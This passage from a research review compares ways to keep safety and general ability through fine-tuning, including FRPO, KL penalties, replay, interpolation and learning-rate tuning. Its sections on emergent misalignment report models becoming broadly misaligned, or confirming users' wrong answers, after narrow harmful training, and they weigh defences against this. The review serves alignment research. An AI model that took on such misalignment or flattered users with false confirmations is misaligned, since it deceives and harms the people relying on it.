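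They then fine-tuned all the weights on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, or on GSM8K. After Alpaca, models trained with λ = 0.2 refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models and several Llama-3 models built to resist attacks or tampering. Safety was harder to preserve when fine-tuning on GSM8K. FRPO slowed Mistral's loss of safety but didn't prevent it, and one Llama-3 model, trained to produce incoherent output on unsafe requests, stayed safer than the FRPO version of Qwen. When the later training was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, smaller values of λ preserved more safety but made the models slightly less helpful.

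Adding 5% of the safety prompts to the GSM8K data, with new responses generated by the model itself, preserved still more safety. FRPO is therefore better seen as an addition to replay than a replacement for it.

To choose λ, the researchers derive the approximation

λ ≈ (standard deviation of the reward) / √(2ρ)

With a reward standard deviation of 0.07 and ρ between 0.02 and 0.3, the formula gives a λ of 0.09 to 0.35, a range that includes the best value found. The match is less exact than it looks, because ρ in the objective covers whole responses and these figures are per token. A 100-token response at 0.1 nats per token has moved 10 nats, for which the formula gives λ = 0.016. The predicted scaling did hold, since rewards in mathematics varied about ten times as much as in safety training and the best λ was ten times larger.

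That result comes from an experiment that tested whether a model kept its mathematical ability after further fine-tuning. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems at several values of λ, then ran SFT with LoRA on 25,000 coding examples.

| Training on mathematics | MATH-500 before code (%) | MATH-500 after code (%) | Coding test after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
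| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 4 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, λ = 1 | 73.0 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.2 | 73.4 | 59.3 | 61.7 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

All the models learned to code about equally well, but the best FRPO model retained 22 points more mathematics performance than the GRPO model. The results below λ = 1 are uneven. Each result averages three fine-tuning runs of the same mathematics model, so chance variation in the mathematics training could explain some of the differences.

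### Why a looser KL penalty helped

Sabbaghi and colleagues also varied β, the strength of the penalty, during safety training. Among values that kept the model helpful and its output diverse, smaller ones produced models that stayed safer after fine-tuning. Their explanation is that a strong penalty confines the search to a small region around the reference model, which leaves less room to find a policy where all nearby policies also earn high rewards.

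Ordinary reinforcement learning should show a related effect. Suppose the reference model answers a harmful request half the time, and the reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. At the optimum, the model answers once in 22,000 attempts for β = 0.1 and once in about 500 million for β = 0.05. Both models would pass a typical refusal test, and both are 0.69 nats from the reference. But later training has to move the first model only 4.3 nats to make it answer half the time again, compared with 9.3 nats for the second.

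### Learning a skill without its side effects

Sometimes the new data push the model toward bad behaviour. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a small set of alignment examples could prevent this while the model still learned the task.

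In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained to give bad medical advice, which stood in for a new skill, while staying well behaved on everything else. The alignment data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In the other experiment, Gemma-2-2B-it learned to find greatest common divisors from data in which every answer a user proposed was correct. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers. The alignment data for this experiment showed an assistant correcting users about capital cities.

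They compared seven methods:

- mixing the alignment data into training, with or without extra weight
- a KL penalty toward the original model on the alignment data
- a penalty on changes in the model's internal representations of those data
- projecting task gradients to be perpendicular to alignment gradients
- Safe LoRA, which projects the adapter onto directions that separate the aligned model from its base
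- DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, alongside the task training
- O-LoRA, which learns the task and the alignment data in perpendicular low-rank subspaces

The trade-off curves plot task performance against general alignment, and no method avoided trading one for the other. For medical advice, the KL penalty and DPO had the best curves. Plain mixing slightly reduced general alignment, and giving the alignment data more weight improved alignment only by lowering task performance. For mathematics, gradient projection gave the best single result, and the KL and representation penalties also looked promising, but the differences between random seeds were large. Safe LoRA and O-LoRA did poorly.

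One likely reason the KL penalty beat mixing is that it starts at zero and acts only when the model drifts. Imitating answers from another source changes the model from the first step, even where its behaviour was already good.

The alignment data mainly protected the model's behaviour on similar examples. The model stopped confirming wrong divisors only when the data included corrections about divisors, not just about capital cities. In a toy version, Gemma learned to assign colours to points by a rule that depended on an accompanying word. Azarbal and colleagues then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, and accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category usually taught the model that word and little else. Using five words from that category helped more, and the benefit often spread to other categories.

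### Defences against broad misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, reached a different ranking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The first two columns average over the four datasets. The last column shows results on a harmless learning test, arithmetic in which plus and times swap meanings.

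| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Misaligned answers in the trained domain (%) | Swapped arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.0 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| Penalty on internal representations | 18.8 | 36.0 | 29.4 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 34.9 |
| Prompt calling the model evil | 11.5 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| 5% random ordinary data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 28.5 |
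| 5% selected ordinary data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 36.1 |

The code adds the persona vector, a pattern of internal activity, during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to produce that pattern. To select ordinary data, the researchers chose answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and dropped refusals. None of those models had been trained on the dataset being tested.

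The KL penalty used by Kaczér and colleagues prevented most broad misalignment, but the model learned none of the swapped arithmetic. The penalty applied to drift on the fine-tuning data, where the model had to change. It still did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, which was 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. These results do not contradict those of Azarbal and colleagues, who applied their penalty to different prompts.

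The mixed-in data also help explain why mixing worked here. The 5% mix contained about 270 examples, nearly as many as Azarbal and colleagues used, but covered a much wider range of requests. Azarbal and colleagues also got better results with a more varied set. The advantage of selected data was smaller in a 32-billion-parameter model, where mixing in 5% removed about 85% of the broad misalignment and the KL penalty removed 91%. Most of these scores come from single runs.

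In a small reinforcement learning test on GSM8K, the persona vector lowered accuracy from 66% to 38% at the strength used in the main experiments. Accuracy rose to 91% without a defence, to 91% with 5% ordinary data, and to 88% with a KL penalty.

A small adapter does not protect alignment by itself, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites cases of emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. The choice of what to remove during training matters more than the adapter's size. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a few persona-related directions from the model's activations throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%, and removing the persona-related directions from the weight gradients had no effect.

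These defences may work only while the constraint is applied. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a KL penalty restricted a model to narrow misbehaviour, but the model became broadly misaligned when training continued without the penalty. The broadly misaligned solution also fit the training data better and was more stable than the narrow one, so ordinary training tends toward it.

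Repairing the model afterward looks easier. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that training on aligned examples of almost any task reduced broad misalignment to near zero, whatever task had caused it. But *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a few steps of harmful training brought the misalignment back in repaired models. Some apparent repairs may also be artefacts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found almost instant realignment, but this result depended largely on differences in response length.

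### Whether a low alignment tax predicts durable alignment

The FRPO experiments come closest to testing this, because they include models with similar capabilities after alignment but different safety after further training. These are the Mistral scores before any GSM8K fine-tuning:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 | 28.7 |
| After safety training with GRPO | 48.4 | 54.9 | 34.4 | 32.3 |
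| After safety training with FRPO | 48.7 | 55.2 | 36.6 | 31.1 |

The average tax was about 1 point for GRPO and 0.6 for FRPO, a difference too small to predict that the GRPO model would lose its refusals much faster. The two models also had similar scores on these tests after fine-tuning, so FRPO did not stay safer by learning less. The mathematics experiment shows more clearly that similar scores before further training can fail to predict the outcome, since models with equal accuracy before the coding stage differed by up to 22 points after it.

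A low alignment tax could be a bad sign for durability if it comes from a strong KL penalty that barely let the model change. The results for β suggest this, although Sabbaghi and colleagues did not report full capability scores at each setting. A high tax does not guarantee durability either, and some durable models have drawbacks. One of the tamper-resistant Llama-3 models in their study fit new data poorly and lost much of its helpfulness during fine-tuning.

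A model's initial safety also doesn't reliably predict how much of it will survive fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that Llama started far safer than Mistral but lost more safety, while Gemma-2-9B started at 2% harmful compliance and averaged only 8.5% after fine-tuning on the same three tasks. The direct test is to fine-tune copies of the aligned model on several ordinary datasets, then measure harmful compliance and over-refusal again.

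## Comparisons of several methods on the same models

Most studies test one method against a plain baseline, each with its own model, data and benchmarks, so the methods are hard to rank across studies. Three studies compared several methods on the same models, and their results appear to disagree. Weight interpolation performed best in the first, no method was best in the second, and ordinary training at a lower learning rate beat interpolation on both measures in the third.

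### Eight methods on OpenLLaMA-3B

Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA-3B because it was small and its public pretraining data let them test replay. They first ran SFT on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then trained on preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main algorithm ran for ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the response to each prompt that the reward model scored highest. They measured the alignment tax on common-sense and science questions, reading comprehension, and French-to-English translation.

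They tested these methods, most of them at several strengths:

| Method | Settings |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | Checkpoints after 2, 4, 6 and 8 rounds |
| L1 and L2 penalties on changes to the weights | Five coefficients each |
| LoRA | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation, which penalizes the squared difference from the starting model's outputs | Three coefficients |
| Moving average of the weights | A method based on Elastic Reset |
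| Interpolation | α from 0 to 1 |
| KL penalty, with PPO | β of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Replay | Pretraining text equal to 0.25 to 4 times the preference data |

Every method that reduced the alignment tax also lowered reward. Interpolation had the best tradeoff almost everywhere and clearly beat the KL penalty. However, the KL comparison covers a narrow range. Below β = 0.05, PPO collapsed before it reached its highest reward, and the model began refusing prompts or leaving sentences unfinished.

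The design may also have favored interpolation. The researchers tested the penalties, LoRA and distillation by fine-tuning the starting model on a fixed set of the best responses from an ordinary run, instead of repeating the ten rounds of sampling with each method. Chen and colleagues later found that training on stored samples can cause much more forgetting than training on fresh ones. Early stopping and interpolation avoided this problem because they used checkpoints from the original run.

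The researchers measured alignment only by a reward model's score, so a method could rank well and still have damaged refusals, calibration or diversity.

### Why replay lost on two of three measures

Replay beat interpolation on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues attribute this to how little of the pretraining data the replayed text covered. They put it at about 0.03% of the 1.2 trillion tokens, so the text behind some abilities may hardly have appeared. That figure matches a replay set of 400 million tokens, the same size as the preference data. The largest replay set was four times that size, or about 0.13% of the pretraining data.

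A small share is not a problem in itself, because a random sample can give an accurate estimate of the average loss on a huge corpus, just as a poll of a few thousand people can describe a large country. In the supervised experiments by Bethune and colleagues, about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text prevented most forgetting in a typical run.

The argument is more convincing if it is about how rarely translated text appears in the pretraining data. Suppose one pretraining token in 100,000 belongs to French text with an English translation. The largest replay set would contain about 16,000 such tokens, or 0.001% of the replay loss, and replaying the whole corpus would give them the same weight. More random text would therefore do little for translation, while a small set of translated passages might help a lot. The result is stronger evidence against random replay than against replay in general.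 It is also compatible with the InstructGPT result that a pretraining mix did better than a larger KL penalty, since Ouyang and colleagues did not compare either method with interpolation.

### CapTrack: seven models and 52 metrics

Thede and colleagues started from seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained each on legal or medical data using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. The study therefore measures how further training affects a finished assistant, not how much capability was lost during the original alignment.

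Its 52 metrics come from 28 benchmarks and fall into three groups:

- **CAN** covers what the model can do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning, and robustness to rewording or a change of language.
- **WILL** covers what it does by default, such as whether it answers, how much it includes, and how long and how heavily formatted its answers are.
- **HOW** covers how reliably it carries out a request, including following constraints, producing valid JSON, calling tools, and keeping to earlier instructions in a conversation.

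One mathematics problem can belong to all three groups. A wrong answer counts against CAN, a refusal against WILL, and a correct answer in broken JSON against HOW.

A few familiar benchmarks can miss most of the change. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. These are changes relative to the model's own starting score, as are the ones below, which show the effect of SFT on legal data averaged over each family:

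| Measure | Group | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the expected content | WILL | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | WILL | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | WILL | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Instruction following | HOW | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

Some of these changes may not count as forgetting. A lawyer might prefer shorter answers with fewer emojis, and Thede and colleagues say such changes can be desirable. Relative scores also exaggerate changes from a low starting point, as in the gradient-projection study. An average over the 52 metrics therefore measures how much the model worsened by one particular standard.

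### DPO against supervised fine-tuning

DPO caused much less drift than SFT. The settings could have been one reason, because DPO ran at a fifth of SFT's learning rate and included an SFT retention term with a weight of 0.2. Thede and colleagues therefore ran a control in which DPO had the same learning rate, batch size, number of examples and mix of domains as SFT. DPO's average loss was 2.7% in the control and 2.4% in the main experiments, compared with 12.7% for SFT, so the learning rate doesn't explain the gap.

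DPO also improved legal reasoning more than SFT did, raising scores on the LegalBench tasks by an average of 4.3% across the seven models, compared with 2.3% for SFT. The medical results were mixed. SFT gained more than DPO with every model on a test of whether a biomedical passage claims causation. But when a judge compared answers to patients' questions with those of the original model, it preferred the DPO models' answers 69% to 89% of the time and the SFT models' only 9% to 42%.

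Running DPO after SFT reversed some of the losses. In the Llama models, the drop in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and coverage went from 14.1% below the original models' level to 4.8% above it. The researchers caution that the recovery could be superficial, since padded answers can also cover more points. About 60% of the preference pairs concerned general chat, reasoning and code, so the data may explain part of the recovery.

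DPO also reduced multilingual robustness by about 9% in some models and made the models less likely to refuse unsafe requests, by 1.1% for Qwen and 7.1% for Llama. In a smaller test of GRPO with a learned legal reward, three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters lost about 4% on average. The Llama model lost the most on instruction following and output format.

### Mitigation in CapTrack

The main mitigation tests used SFT on the same three medium-sized models. Replacing the legal data with Tülu 3, a public collection of general instructions, reduced some losses and increased others. Adding general data to the legal data also had mixed effects, and sometimes increased the drift in default behaviour. This is not very surprising, because the "replayed" examples were substitutes for the models' original instruction data, which was not released.

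The weight-averaging experiments mainly used TIES, which keeps only the largest weight changes before merging. Giving the original model more weight preserved more general ability but lost more of the gain in legal performance. Lowering LoRA's rank had the same effect. Linear interpolation and several other merging formulas, tested on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, had the same tradeoff. Applying DPO to an already merged model recovered part of the lost legal performance.

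Thede and colleagues correctly conclude that global constraints reduce forgetting at the expense of learning, but this doesn't establish which method retains the most for the same amount of learning. The slope and curvature of each method's tradeoff matter for that comparison, and they report that both differed between merging formulas. They varied the learning rate only for LoRA, so their results can't show whether merging beats plain SFT with a lower learning rate.

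### The learning-rate study

The third comparison, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, appeared at ICLR in 2026. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the OpenLLaMA-3B study, suspected that many reports of severe forgetting came from overly aggressive training. They fine-tuned small Qwen and Gemma models on tasks the models did badly at, including MedCalc, which requires medical calculations based on a patient's notes. They measured general capabilities by averaging scores on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, leaving out any test on which the model initially scored under 50%.

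The table averages three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. All scores are percentages.

| Method | MedCalc at 10⁻⁶ | General at 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General at 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| L2 penalty | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Interpolation | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| FLOW (fixed weight per example) | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
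| TALR (changing weight per token) | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

At the higher learning rate, interpolation raises the general score by 26 points but lowers the MedCalc score by 16. Lowering the learning rate instead raises the general score by 31 points and lowers the MedCalc score by only 2. Ordinary SFT at the lower rate beats interpolation at the higher rate on both measures, but someone who ran only the higher rate would conclude from the gain in general score that interpolation is valuable.

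The baseline results call for some caution. Jiacheng Lin and colleagues took their settings from an earlier paper, and their table has only one interpolation result per learning rate instead of a curve. They ran LoRA at the same learning rates as full fine-tuning, although it usually needs a much higher one, a problem that also complicates the dispute over LoRA and forgetting. With Gemma, LoRA's general score was 12.41% at both rates, so something other than gradual forgetting probably went wrong.

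### Why a high learning rate flatters every regularizer

A simple model of noisy training shows the problem. Each update consists of a useful step and a random error, which arises because the batch is only a sample of the data. After T updates at learning rate η, the useful steps have moved the weights a distance proportional to η · T. The errors partly cancel, and the square of their total length grows in proportion to η² · T. At a fifth of the rate, the same progress takes five times as many updates, and the squared random movement is

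(η/5)² · 5T = η² · T / 5

or one-fifth as large. This random movement does nothing for the new task but can still disturb old abilities.

If the learning rate is too high, almost any method that makes the model change less will appear to prevent forgetting, including a penalty on distance from the original model or averaging with the old weights. A fair baseline for a regularizer is therefore unregularized training at its own best learning rate. Early stopping is not a full substitute for tuning the rate, because it removes useful training steps along with harmful ones.

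Jiacheng Lin and colleagues derive a bound with a similar form. If training improves the new task by Δ, with steps of effective size λ, then

rise in general loss ≤ k₁ · Δ + k₂ · Δ² · λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term. The first remains however slowly the model learns, which fits their finding that a low rate doesn't always remove the damage. An upper bound can't show how much forgetting will actually occur, though.

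In the theory, both constants depend mostly on "hard" tokens, to which the model gives a low probability before training. Models trained only on short labels, which contain few such tokens, tolerated a higher learning rate than models trained on worked reasoning. TALR reduces the influence of hard tokens by multiplying each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the token's current probability and τ adapts to the batch. At τ = 0.5, a token with p = 0.9 keeps 81% of its weight and one with p = 0.1 keeps 1%. As the model learns the harder tokens, their weight rises. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* supports the same explanation, reporting that limiting updates from such tokens reduced forgetting outside the training distribution by 11.54%. Hard tokens may also help explain why on-policy data causes less forgetting, since a model rarely samples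 tokens it considers very unlikely.

Developers have to find the best learning rate for each task. When the researchers taught a coding model mathematics with 395,000 examples, 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best and 5 × 10⁻⁷ was too low for the model to learn well. Low rates can also take longer. In the MedCalc runs, Gemma-3-4B at 10⁻⁶ did best after about 12 passes through the data, so a developer who stopped after one or two might wrongly reject that rate.

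Adding a KL penalty to SFT made almost no difference at any of three learning rates. This is weak evidence against KL penalties in general, because the experiment tested only one small coefficient, 0.001, and used the K3 estimator. K3 estimates the divergence properly only on tokens sampled from the model itself, and SFT tokens come from the dataset.

Large losses still occur. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (October 2026) reports that SFT lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 points. In one example, mathematics accuracy rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following the requested format. The first check for any such result is whether a lower learning rate would have given the same gain.

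### Reconciling the results

Model size probably explains little of the disagreement. Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting in models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, except that smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources. But all three studies tested their mitigation methods on models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the rankings may not hold for larger models.

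The training method matters more. Yong Lin and colleagues adjusted which answers a model preferred on prompts it could already answer, so part of the weight change may be enough to gain most of the reward. For MedCalc, the models had to learn calculations they mostly got wrong, and undoing part of the weight change removed much of the new skill. That fits the failed merges of Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3, which had also learned a new specialty.

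The measured loss also depends on the benchmark. Jiacheng Lin and colleagues found that a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ did much less harm on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU than on mathematics, code and instruction following, which require longer answers. CapTrack also counts changes in style. A method could therefore show almost no loss on one suite and a large loss on another without the results contradicting each other.

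The choice of learning rate may also have affected the OpenLLaMA-3B study's results. Its main runs used 10⁻⁵, the highest of three rates tested, and it didn't include a lower rate among the competing methods. Interpolation's lead could be smaller against a run with a lower rate. The study also found a smaller alignment tax with DPO than with the other algorithms, but this may be because DPO ran at 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the main rate. CapTrack's matched control makes it more plausible that DPO itself preserves capabilities better, although CapTrack compared it with ordinary SFT.

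No one has yet tuned the learning rate for preference training and then compared interpolation, replay and a KL penalty against the best runs that use none of them. Interpolation has been shown to rank first only on one 3-billion-parameter model trained at a fairly high learning rate.

### Practical differences

The methods' practical demands are easier to compare than their performance. LoRA, like interpolation, lets a developer change the balance between capability and alignment after training, because multiplying the finished adapter by a number between 0 and 1 interpolates between the original and fine-tuned weights. The last column of the table includes results from earlier sections, so its entries come from different models and are not a ranking.

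| Method | Data needed | Compute cost | Adjustable after training? | Tested effects on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | None | Often more training steps | No | Not tested in the learning-rate study, which used SFT on domain tasks |
| Early stopping | None | Less than a full run | Yes, among saved checkpoints | Gave up reward on OpenLLaMA-3B |
| KL penalty | Prompts for the behaviour to protect | A second model in memory and an extra pass over each response | No | Raised win rates with learned rewards on small Qwen2.5 models; very high β cut InstructGPT's reward |
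| SFT retention term in DPO | None beyond the preference pairs | Very little | No | Prevented a fall in refusals in two small models |
| On-policy data | Prompts and a way to score responses | High, because the model keeps generating text | No | Llama-3.1-8B kept its chat win rate after GRPO on other tasks |
| Replay | Old examples or a close substitute | Grows with the amount replayed; doubled InstructGPT's training time | No | Lowered InstructGPT's truthfulness; replayed refusals made Mistral-7B safer but raised over-refusal |
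| Interpolation | None, but both checkpoints | Almost none, apart from testing each ratio | Yes | Slightly raised two Zephyr models' win rates; merging with a base model lost much of the reduction in toxicity |
| LoRA | None | Less memory than full fine-tuning | Yes, by scaling the adapter | Made several models safer with SFT; results with DPO were mixed |
| L1 or L2 penalty on weight changes | None | A stored copy of the starting weights | No | Gave up reward on OpenLLaMA-3B |
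| Gradient projection | A few hundred examples of the abilities to protect | About 60% more time in one SFT test | No | With DPO, made Qwen2.5-7B safer than ordinary training did, but Llama-3.1-8B less safe |
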